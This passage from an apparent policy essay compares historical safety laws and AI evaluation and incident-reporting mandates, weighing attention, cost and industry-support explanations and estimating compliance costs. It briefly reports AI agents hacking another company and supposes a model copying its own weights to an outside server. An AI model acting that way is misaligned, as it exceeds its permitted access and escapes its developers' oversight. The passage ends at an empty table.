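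Culpepper and his co-authors ran an experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to test how reading about a corporate scandal affects voters. In March 2023 they surveyed people about technology regulation. Ten days later they invited the same people back and randomly assigned them to read one of two articles. One described the 2018 scandal in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The other described the ordinary business of a retailer such as Office Depot. In all, 3,986 people completed both surveys.

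The scandal article raised support for regulation in all four countries, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. Among centrists and conservatives who read it, the share strongly in favour rose from 36% to 50%, and among progressives from 53% to 63%. Readers also came to consider the issue more important. This is good evidence that coverage of a scandal can change minds across party lines, even five years after the event. But the researchers gave people a long article and questioned them in the same survey. Outside an experiment, many people would never have read it, and others would have turned their attention to other news.

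Public attention does not always help regulation, either. Culpepper's 2021 article describes a Swiss initiative on inheritance tax. Business associations united against it and argued that the tax would kill small and medium-sized companies. Newspapers picked up the argument, and public opinion turned against the initiative.

### Steamboats

Laws that order a company to run tests, admit inspectors or report failures are more like the AI mandates than bans on CFCs or lead are. The first US federal safety law was of this kind. The boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838. By one estimate, about 150 people were dead or missing, while the figures in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* imply more than 180. The president signed the law 73 days after the explosion.

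The statute the U.S. Congress passed required district judges to appoint inspectors for hulls and boilers, and required owners to get a new licence to carry passengers or goods. It also made a burst boiler evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, calls the rules loosely worded, and they never specified how safe a boiler had to be. President Jackson had asked Congress in December 1833 to deal with steamboat accidents, and Congress was slow to pass even this modest law.

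Reformers soon wanted more regulation, and in January 1844 a bill in the U.S. Congress would have set qualifications for the engineers of high-pressure steamboats. Congress did not require engineers to hold licences until the much stricter Steamboat Act of 30 August 1852. That act also specified boiler materials, required inspectors to test boilers with water pressure and set up a national inspection system with nine supervising inspectors.

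The president signed the Steamboat Act 33 days after the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River while racing a competitor, killing at least 70 people. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* also reports seven boiler explosions, with more than 700 deaths, in the eight months before the law. Congress took about eight months to act if the first explosion was the trigger, and about one month if the fire was. The fire also doesn't explain the clauses on boilers very well. The proposal to regulate engineers was already old by the time of either event.

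Opponents in the Senate objected to federal interference with private property and business, and resistance continued after the steamboat law passed. In December 1852, Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* attacked a petition that the magazine said was really aimed at repeal, and argued that every steamboat company had had enough time to prepare. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a further controversy over a safety device that the Treasury introduced under the law.

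A statistical study, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, found that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 law did not. It also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning. The second finding supports the attention view in one respect, because Congress acted while the underlying risk was falling. It also gives some support to the cost explanation, because owners who were already improving their boilers had less to lose from inspection.

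The worst steamboat disaster did not lead to the fastest law. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. By a common estimate, over 1,700 died. Congress did not overhaul steamboat inspection until February 1871, nearly six years later. The explosion came less than two weeks after Lincoln's assassination, as the Civil War was ending, so it competed with other major news for public attention. The boat was also overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, which a legislator could see as a failure to enforce existing law.

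### New drugs

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died. Federal law did not require a safety test, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because its label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

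President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after doctors reported the first deaths. By then Congress had been arguing over versions of the bill for five years. Makers of proprietary medicines had fought hardest against FDA control of their advertising, and in March 1938 Congress gave that power to the Federal Trade Commission instead. The original bill did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress added that requirement, the most important provision, after the deaths, so Kingdon's sequence fits only the rest of the bill.

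Complying with the clause was fairly cheap for careful companies because they already ran toxicity tests. A manufacturer sent its evidence to the FDA and could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

The 1962 amendments placed a much heavier burden on the industry. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a bill in April 1961, after long hearings on drug prices, and by June 1962 opponents had weakened it badly. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and its American distributor had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for trials. Both chambers passed a strengthened bill without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

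Companies now had to prove through controlled studies that a drug worked, and a company whose drug did not work had no cheap alternative. Companies also had to report adverse reactions to the FDA. The effectiveness requirement also covered drugs that the agency had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 such products ineffective.

Thalidomide did work as a sedative, however, and the FDA had blocked it under the 1938 law. The rules on drug trials were a direct response to the scandal, but the effectiveness requirement came from Kefauver's earlier campaign. This resembles the pattern Kingdon described, in which advocates attach an existing proposal to a new problem. The industry still won a concession in the bargaining, because Congress dropped Kefauver's plan to make companies license their patents to competitors.

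### Chemicals, tyres and cyberattacks

The later cases are mainly reporting laws. In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands. In August 1985 a leak from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to report dangerous releases immediately and toxic emissions annually.

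Companies objected to the paperwork and feared for their trade secrets, and a broad version of the emissions reports survived in the House by a single vote. But some states already had right-to-know laws, and the chemical industry's trade association had started a voluntary programme to share information with nearby communities. Congress also attached the reporting duties to a much larger bill renewing Superfund, the toxic waste cleanup programme. Much of the delay came from an argument over the taxes that would pay for the cleanup, so the 22 months are a poor measure of resistance to reporting.

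The TREAD Act became law less than three months after Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres on 9 August 2000. Regulators eventually linked the tyres' failures to more than 200 deaths, many of them in Ford Explorers that rolled over. Ford had already replaced tyres abroad without telling the American regulator, which no law required it to do. A House member introduced the bill on 14 September, and President Clinton signed it on 1 November. The Act requires vehicle and tyre makers to report foreign recalls and claims of death or injury that may point to a defect. Manufacturers worried about criminal penalties and the release of confidential data, but they already held most of the information they would have to report. Regular reporting started only in late 2003.

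In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast for several days. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on 15 March 2022. A federal commission had recommended such a law in 2020. Companies called the 24-hour reporting deadline in one Senate bill unworkable. The final act gives them 72 hours to report incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments, and offers some protection from liability.

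CIRCIA leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide exactly who must report and what they must report, and no one has to report until a final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the act became law. Counting only the months to signature makes CIRCIA look much faster than it has been.

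In the table, "low", "moderate" and "high" are rough judgements of what each law required beyond existing practice.

| Law | Trigger | Main industry objection | Likely cost | Months from trigger to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act, 1838 | *Moselle* explosion, April 1838 | Federal interference in private business | Low: inspections with vague standards | 2 |
| Steamboat Act, 1852 | *Henry Clay* fire, July 1852, after seven explosions | Interference with property and business | High: boiler standards, tests and licensed crews | 1 |
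| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | FDA control of advertising | Moderate: safety tests that careful companies already ran | 8 |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide report, July 1962 | Patent licensing and government control of research | High: controlled studies and review of older drugs | 3 |
| Chemical-reporting law, 1986 | Bhopal leak, December 1984 | Paperwork and trade secrets | Moderate: release reports and emissions estimates | 22 |
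| TREAD Act, 2000 | Firestone recall, August 2000 | Criminal penalties and confidentiality | Low to moderate: reports from existing records | 3 |
| CIRCIA, 2022 | Colonial Pipeline attack, May 2021 | Short deadlines and legal exposure | Low to moderate: CISA later put industry's cost at $1.4 billion over 11 years | 10 |

### Data breaches

The spread of data-breach laws is harder to account for with either explanation. In April 2002 an intruder got into a California state data centre that held payroll records on about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. By the end of September, California had enacted a law requiring companies and state agencies to tell people when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal data. Kingdon would have counted the breach as a focusing event partly because it affected the policymakers themselves.

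In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified Californians that criminals had obtained their records. People in other states asked why they had not been told, and the company soon notified them too. Many states then copied California's notification law. Each new law cost national companies less than the one before, because they already had procedures for sending notices. But the last two states, South Dakota and Alabama, did not pass their laws until March 2018, more than 15 years after California.

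The two states may have waited because the laws had become less necessary, not because of cost, since a large company that had to notify customers in 48 states would probably notify those in Alabama too. Legislators there had little reason to resist a rule or to want one, like the "bystanders" in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's classification. Still, the two states acted within seven months of a very large shock, which fits the attention view.

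That shock came in September 2017, when the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed that attackers had taken personal data on about 143 million Americans, a figure it later raised to about 147 million. Members of Congress held angry hearings, and bills for a national breach-notification law already existed, the first from 2003. A national law would have added little cost, because nearly every state already required notices. Many companies wanted a federal law, provided it replaced the state ones.

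In May 2018 Congress gave consumers the right to freeze their credit files for free, but it did not create a general duty to report breaches. Much of the disagreement was about preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. Companies wanted a single national standard, while state attorneys general and consumer groups refused to give up stronger state rules. Both sides preferred the existing mix of state laws to the other's bill. Kingdon's theory can accommodate the failure if political conditions were unfavorable, but it would have been hard to know that in advance from the theory alone.

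### Cost against the size of the shock

Cost does not explain how quickly these laws passed. It would put the 1852 and 1962 acts among the slowest, but they were the fastest and fourth fastest of the seven. The number of deaths does not explain it either. Bhopal killed far more people than any other trigger in the table and led to the slowest law, although the deaths were in another country. The *Sultana* killed several times as many people as the *Moselle* and the *Henry Clay* together.

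The timing of congressional sessions explains much of the variation. Congress ended its session two days after the president signed the 1838 law, one day after the 1852 law, three days after the 1962 law and one day after the 1986 law. It had adjourned nine days before Roosevelt signed the 1938 act. For these laws, the months in the table partly measure how long before the end of a session the disaster happened. A disaster in July can seem to have had much more influence than one in December only because it happened closer to the end of the session.

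The cases better support the attention view's claim that disasters revive existing proposals. This happened in most of them, and the proposals had usually stalled until then. TREAD is the clearest exception, since its sponsor introduced the bill after the recall. The influence of cost is clearer in what the final laws contained. Even when companies couldn't stop a law, they could still win concessions while the public was watching. Drug makers avoided compulsory patent licensing in 1962, and in 2022 companies got 72 hours to report incidents instead of 24.

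Seven laws are too few to show which explanation is better. If cost had no effect on speed, the two high-cost laws would still be the two slowest about one time in 21 by chance. So even a perfect match with the cost explanation would have been only modest evidence for it, and the poor match here is not strong evidence against it. Changing the trigger for one law, such as counting from the first explosion before the 1852 act, would also reorder the list.

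The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Researchers remember sulfanilamide and thalidomide because famous laws followed, so a list like this makes disasters look more effective than they are. Focusing events also work differently at different times and in different policy areas, according to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*. A fairer test would take every accident or breach above a fixed size in several industries, record what bills were pending and what they would cost, and count how many passed within two sessions. That sample would include Equifax and the *Sultana*, along with many disasters that nobody now connects with any law.

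## The view that laws pass when part of the industry wants them

Companies sometimes campaign for laws that will bind them. DuPont eventually wanted limits on CFCs, and after the Equifax breach many companies asked Congress for a national notification law. Once a large company backs a bill, the bill's opponents can no longer claim to speak for the whole industry. The cost and attention explanations leave out this kind of support, because both treat industry as an opponent that either sees too little at stake to fight or loses the influence to win.

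### Rules that burden rivals

The economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. Companies cannot force people to act as governments can, so Stigler expected industries to use government power to obtain subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes and fix prices. He thought an industry with political influence would usually prefer limits on new competitors over cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract newcomers who would take a share.

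Stigler tested the idea on trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared weight limits across the 48 states. Trucks competed less with railroads where the average rail haul was long, and limits on four-wheel trucks were looser there, by about 2,900 pounds for every extra 100 miles. Limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better.

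Legislators who only wanted to protect the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so this result doesn't favour Stigler's theory over one in which legislators act more for the public good. Trucking is also a loose parallel to AI, because the railroads wanted rules for another industry, while an AI developer that supports an evaluation requirement will have to comply with it too.

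A ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman is less absolute, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that rules on new drugs or banks may protect the public on balance, but points out that large firms can bear the costs far more easily than small ones. After the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, many smaller banks left the market.

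A company with no replacement product to sell can still profit from a rule that hurts its rivals more. Suppose a testing rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for Tamarack, which takes in $2 billion, but 10% for a rival that takes in $50 million. If the rival closes and its customers bring Tamarack $8 million a year in profit, the rule leaves Tamarack $3 million a year better off.

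The California and New York laws don't work this way, because their penalties would not apply to the small rival in the example. A large developer could still gain an advantage over an equally large competitor that tests less, but this is narrower than the advantage of keeping newcomers out. Stigler expected politics to favour small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. The exemptions for small AI developers are more like that pattern than like a barrier to entry.

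### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review costly regulations. To his surprise, some of the companies that had to follow those regulations were afraid he would get rid of the rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. The two groups can support the same law without sharing a motive or meeting.

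Campaigners give legislators a reason for the law that they can defend in public, and companies can give them money for elections. In the lobbying formula, this support raises *p*, the bill's chance of passing if no one fights it. Yandle thought such alliances succeed most often when the public is already worried about a problem, so his theory partly depends on the attention view, in which a disaster can quickly create many new campaigners.

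The theory is easy to apply too widely, because almost any safety law helps some company. Drug makers that already ran toxicity tests presumably gained from the 1938 law that required them, since careless competitors now had to pay for tests too. But that gain doesn't show that they helped pass the law. An analyst would need evidence that they campaigned for it and that the campaign changed votes.

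### One federal law instead of fifty

E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) that industries reluctantly accept a federal law to escape inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. DeShazo and Freeman call this "defensive preemption" in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007). They add that state laws often leave campaigners dissatisfied too, so both sides turn to Congress at about the same time.

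Suppose Tamarack expects ten states to consider ten different testing laws. Each would cost it $4 million a year and has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected total is $20 million a year. A federal law that costs $12 million a year and replaces all ten would save Tamarack an expected $8 million. Tamarack would rather have no law anywhere, but it cannot get that. A federal law that left the state laws in place would raise its expected cost to $32 million, so Tamarack supports the federal law only if it preempts the state ones.

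Tamarack's interest in a federal law also depends on how much the state laws differ. If the states copied one another, the first law might cost $4 million and each of the others only $500,000. All ten would cost $8.5 million, and Tamarack would have no reason to want the federal law. New York copied much of California's wording, which may therefore have reduced the industry's interest in a federal mandate.

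### Car exhaust, 1965 and 1967

Elliott and his co-authors drew on the first important federal laws on air pollution. In 1964 California's regulators approved exhaust-control devices from independent manufacturers, which under state law meant that new cars would need controls from the 1966 model year. The car companies had said they needed longer, but they met the deadline with their own designs.

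Congress passed the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act on 20 October 1965 under pressure from the public and from state governments, notably California's, according to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act*. The industry had at first resisted federal controls because of their potential cost, according to EBSCO's *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Act of 1965*. By then, however, it already had to build cleaner cars for California, and the first federal standards, for 1968 models, closely followed California's. This made the federal standards cheaper to meet, so supporters of the cost explanation can cite this case too.

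The 1965 Act let federal officials set emission standards for new cars but did not expressly stop states from setting their own. Dwyer (1995), in *The Practice of Federalism Under the Clean Air Act*, quotes a 1965 Senate report which warned that varying state standards "could result in chaos" for manufacturers, dealers and users. In the Air Quality Act of 1967, Congress barred every state from setting standards for new cars except California, whose rules had worried carmakers most. The Senate report on that law gave "undue economic strain on the industry" as a reason for the ban.

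The protection proved less valuable than it must have looked in 1967. Three years later Congress used its authority to require steep emissions cuts in the 1970 Clean Air Act. It later allowed other states with polluted air to adopt California's standards, so manufacturers again faced two sets of rules. Dwyer notes that the companies did not favor federal control on principle. In the 1990s they argued that a federal provision for a commission of northeastern states was unconstitutional because it made those states join without their consent.

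Elliott and his co-authors also said that the soft-coal industry wanted uniform federal rules. It got less than the carmakers did, because the 1967 law left states responsible for adopting air quality standards.

Johnston, in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, credits state governments instead, arguing that older, heavily developed states were already moving towards regulation and could gain a competitive advantage if Congress imposed minimum standards on less developed ones. That explains limits on factories better than limits on cars, because a factory can move to a state with weaker rules, whereas a car company wants to sell the same model everywhere. According to Dwyer, members of Congress drew much the same distinction, justifying uniform rules for new factories by the risk that states would compete for business, and uniform rules for cars by the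 prospect of fifty different standards.

### Appliances, 1986 and 1987

California set efficiency standards for refrigerators and other household appliances in the 1970s. In 1978 Congress told the Department of Energy to set national ones, but under President Reagan the department decided that standards weren't justified for most products. A federal appeals court rejected that decision in 1985. By then several other states had passed standards or were drafting them, and manufacturers might have to make different refrigerators for different states.

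Their trade associations negotiated a bill with environmental groups led by the Natural Resources Defense Council. Congress passed it in October 1986, but Reagan refused to sign it, and it died because Congress had adjourned. Sponsors introduced nearly the same bill in January 1987, and he signed it on 17 March.

The National Appliance Energy Conservation Act set standards for about a dozen kinds of product and required the department to review them on a fixed schedule. In return, manufacturers got a ban on separate state standards for those products, unless a state obtained a waiver. They also got time to prepare, since the limits on refrigerators did not take effect until 1990.

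This case is better evidence for the industry-support view than the car laws. When Reagan blocked the first bill, manufacturers could have abandoned the deal and gone back to opposing federal standards. They kept supporting it, and the second bill became law within about ten weeks. But the state laws that had led them to negotiate were still in force, and efficient models were already on sale in California, so compliance was unlikely to ruin any manufacturer. The veto also shows that industry support may not persuade a president who objects to the regulation itself.

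### Support without a law

DeShazo and Freeman expected climate policy to follow the same course. States had begun to limit greenhouse gases while Congress did nothing, and companies had responded by asking for uniform federal rules. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change*, John Dingell and Rick Boucher, the House Democrats in charge of climate legislation, argued that avoiding a patchwork of state and local rules was one of the main reasons industry would support a national programme. DeShazo and Freeman thought federal legislation would probably soon include cap-and-trade, a system that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits.

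The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Johnston argues that this was because most states would have lost economically from such a law in the short and medium term. Support from some companies did little to win over senators whose states depended on other companies. As with breach notification after Equifax, Congress did not pass federal rules even though part of industry wanted them.

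### The division among AI companies

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for a federal policy that would override state AI laws. In return, OpenAI offered to cooperate with the government voluntarily, not under a mandate. But that June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and called for a federal law requiring developers to be open about their testing. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against state rules on AI development, and Andreessen Horowitz favoured a single, light national framework.

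As late as April 2026, Arbel, in *Catalytic Regulation*, wrote that even fairly light proposals met organised resistance from technology companies, which had successfully portrayed any rule as a European-style burden. By September the leading developers sounded different. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. On 12 September Amodei published an essay that urged a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

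Two days later, President Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Stigler would probably have answered that they never had, so the leaders now calling for regulation must expect to survive it or even profit from it. But the agreement on 12 September concerned the pace of development. An executive who endorses an essay hasn't committed to any particular evaluation or reporting duty, and may oppose a bill that contains one.

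The timing also makes it hard to say what moved the companies. OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in 2025 but asked for a mandate in 2026. Defensive preemption could explain the change, because California and New York had passed their laws in between. So could the attention view, because OpenAI's own agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, that July.

Election spending is better evidence of commitment to a position than public statements, which cost little. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors started Leading the Future with more than $100 million in pledges. This network of political committees opposes most state regulation of AI. Meta announced its own committees, with tens of millions of dollars. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

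These sums suggest that the opponents of regulation had several times as much money, but they still didn't get everything they wanted. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. The governor signed the Act the next month, but only after negotiating changes to it.

Such spending can work before an election, because a legislator who sees a colleague attacked over one bill may decide not to sponsor another. A rival committee weakens that threat by promising to defend sponsors. The number of winners each side backed is a poor measure of either effect, because a committee that supports 20 candidates in safe seats can claim 20 victories without having changed anything, and many of its advertisements may not mention AI.

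### Supporters and companies that have conceded

A company may endorse a bill only because sponsors have already weakened it, or because it looks certain to pass. Industry support would then result from the bill's progress. Suppose a strict bill would cost a company $50 million and has a 60% chance of passing, for an expected cost of $30 million. Sponsors offer to replace it with a mild bill that would cost $10 million and would certainly pass if the company stopped fighting. Accepting lowers the company's expected cost by $20 million, so it may testify for the mild bill even though it would prefer no bill at all.

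In some cases, a company's support helps explain what a law required, but something else had already persuaded legislators to act. The car companies seem largely to fit this pattern. They resisted federal controls because of the cost, but had to comply with California's controls whatever Congress did. DuPont's change of position in 1986 also partly fits, because one of its scientists believed that strict regulation was coming anyway.

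Even a grudging endorsement can decide whether a bill passes. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 legislators, 45 support a bill, 40 oppose it, and 15 would vote for it only if they could name a major company that says it can comply. If one company says it can, the bill passes with 60 votes instead of failing with 45. Even if the company is unenthusiastic, its statement protects the 15 from the charge that they are destroying an industry, and makes it harder for competitors to claim that compliance is impossible.

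This is a good reason to count reluctant supporters, but the objection is still partly right. If state laws or a disaster forced the company to negotiate, its endorsement helped the law pass, but that earlier pressure caused the endorsement. A researcher who treats every endorsement as an independent cause will overstate the effect of industry support.

The date a company endorsed a bill helps to tell the two kinds of supporter apart. A willing supporter backs the bill as introduced, while its passage is still in doubt, whereas one that has conceded tends to back it after it has been amended or after a committee vote has made the outcome fairly clear. The changes a company requests also help, especially if it asks sponsors to keep a costly duty they were ready to drop. Evidence of these requests usually has to come from letters and draft amendments, because companies must list the bills they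 lobbied on in federal lobbying reports but don't have to disclose which side they took.

What a company does when the pressure eases is also evidence of whether it wanted a law or only conceded to one. The appliance makers gave some evidence of wanting one in 1987, when they stood by a deal that the president had just blocked. Anthropic's $20 million is fairly good evidence of willingness because no pending bill required it to fund other people's campaigns, although a company can also spend money to influence the terms of laws it expects. OpenAI's call for national rules is weaker evidence because it came after two states had acted. If Congress overrode those state laws without imposing any duties itself, a company that had only conceded would have no further reason to ask for a mandate.

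## Are evaluation and incident reporting cheap for AI developers?

If cost decides whether evaluation and reporting laws pass, the ones that passed should have been cheap for the companies they bind. The other two views allow for expensive laws, because an alarmed public, or a large company that wants a law, can get an expensive one passed.

Election spending gives some reason to doubt that the duties are cheap. The backers of Leading the Future pledged more than $100 million, largely to fight state regulation of AI. Spending that much is odd if a reporting law costs a developer a few million dollars a year. Either the duties cost more than their text suggests, or the opponents are trying to stop something else.

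### What developers already do

The largest companies already do a good deal voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the leading American developers have since done so. They also usually publish a system card with a new model, but not always. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, and said the release was experimental. A month later OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

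Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, with the developer's agreement. Private testers also depend on the developer's cooperation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluation typically happens when a developer opts in or pays for it. They cite reports that developers limit what evaluators can learn about a model and give them very little time.

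In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators in their companies and give them the kind of access employees have. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Kalkar and colleagues, tensions over what the evaluators may publish already threaten their independence.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1, so most developers are presumably below it, and they consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

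Disclosure has wide gaps too. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had not settled on transparency norms. They said outsiders knew too little about how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects after release. Their report predates both state laws, so some of these gaps may have narrowed.

Even a law that copied the best voluntary practice would add obligations for the company that set that practice. A large developer whose model is above California's computing threshold can no longer publish its report three weeks late. If it wants to drop a test when a rival is about to release something, it must first change its framework. A developer that has barely started testing would have to hire a team to comply with the same law.

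### Where the 17% comes from

The most quoted cost figure is 17%, supposedly what the EU AI Act adds to the cost of AI. The numbers behind it come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. The study estimated what five duties would add to the cost of an average AI product that takes €170,000 to develop: €2,763 for training data, €4,390 for record-keeping, €3,627 for providing information, €7,764 for human oversight, and €10,733 for robustness and accuracy. The total is €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000.

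Those duties apply only to high-risk uses of AI, such as software that assesses students. Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% of AI products would fall into that group. The 17% figure applies to a company that does none of the required work already. They expected existing practice and learning to cut the cost by about 36% by 2025, bringing the overhead down to 11%. They left out some costs, notably fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and priced certification separately, at €16,800 to €23,000 per product.

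Later accounts soon left out these conditions. A headline from DataGuidance, a legal information service, put compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* gave the think tank's estimate for the whole economy in its title and put the cost to a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000.

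CEPS, the think tank that had led the original study, replied in September 2021 with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. The paper called the extrapolation factually incorrect because it applied the cost to all AI spending and ignored what companies already did. CEPS guessed that the €400,000 came from adding the highest cost of setting up a quality management system (€330,000) to a year's maintenance (€71,400), but only a company with no such system would pay both.

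The correction had limited effect. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, repeated the €400,000 and 17% figures and applied the €400,000 to AI "systems and models". Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, gave 17% as the upper limit for an AI system, again without the conditions. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) still used the headline *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* when arguing for simplifying the Act on behalf of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE.

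The 17% figure does not cover general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, and negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models later. A developer that sells hiring software built on its own model might face both sets of duties, but the figure can't be used to estimate the cost of evaluating the model itself.

### What it costs to test a model

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more relevant. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models, estimated the cost of complying with a draft from the European Parliament, not the final law. For GPT-4, it estimated that compliance would cost about €1 million, or 0.22% of a total investment of €457 million. Applying the 17% to GPT-4 would give €78 million, enough to employ more than 250 people for a year at the San Francisco salaries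 The Future Society assumed.

About half of the million euros pays for internal evaluation. The Future Society assumed that the developer would add two highly paid testers and three legal and operations staff for about four months. It counted only work beyond the testing companies already did, so its estimate is close to the net cost of compliance, except that it leaves out delay, disclosure and legal exposure. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold for California's law, the estimate is €644,042 for internal evaluation and about €1.4 million in total.

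The percentages are small partly because The Future Society divided compliance costs by an investment figure that includes buying the chips, which the developer can use again for later models. Compliance would be a larger share of the cost of renting chips for a single training run. Salaries for AI researchers have also risen since 2023. But the estimate would have to be far too low to change the conclusion, because compliance costs ten times as high would still be only 0.7% of the €2 billion investment in a model of that size.

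A few tests could be much more expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that current methods for measuring whether a model helps novices make biological weapons rely heavily on human experts. It suggests that a large firm could manage this but a smaller one might not. California and New York let developers choose their own tests, so a company that can't afford such a trial can leave it out of its framework.

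### What it costs to report an incident

The closest large cost estimate for incident reporting is for cyberattacks. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, expects its rule under the 2022 cyber-incident law to cover up to 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years. CISA estimates that the rule would cost industry $1.4 billion, or about $6,650 per report. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* gives a total of $2.6 billion, including $1.2 billion in federal spending.

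Writing one report should cost less than $6,650. CISA's proposal in the Federal Register (2024) also estimates the costs of learning the rule and of preserving data and records. Organisations that never suffer an attack would pay some of those costs too.

An AI incident may be harder to describe than a ransomware attack, and the EU also asks for a root-cause analysis. If each report cost a hundred times CISA's average, ten reports a year would cost Tamarack, the invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, about $6.7 million, or a third of one per cent of its revenue. Detecting incidents probably costs more than reporting them. But a developer would want to know if a model had copied its weights to an outside server even without a legal requirement, so the law is responsible for only part of that cost.

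Nobody can yet compare CISA's forecast with what companies spend. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the agency sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, after missing another deadline, and that the rule was still under review in November. Companies had objected to the rule's scope, its cost and its overlap with other reporting duties.

### Outside audits and the people to do them

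The Future Society estimated that an external evaluation would cost between €101,162 and €410,201 per model, depending on the model's size, and allowed for a second evaluation after a failed one. It drew on interviews and costs in other regulated industries, such as cars and medical devices. The outside testers it knew of were academics and non-profits, and it did not consider their charges a market price.

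These estimates measure quite different things, so it makes little sense to add them up or quote one in place of another.

| Duty | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
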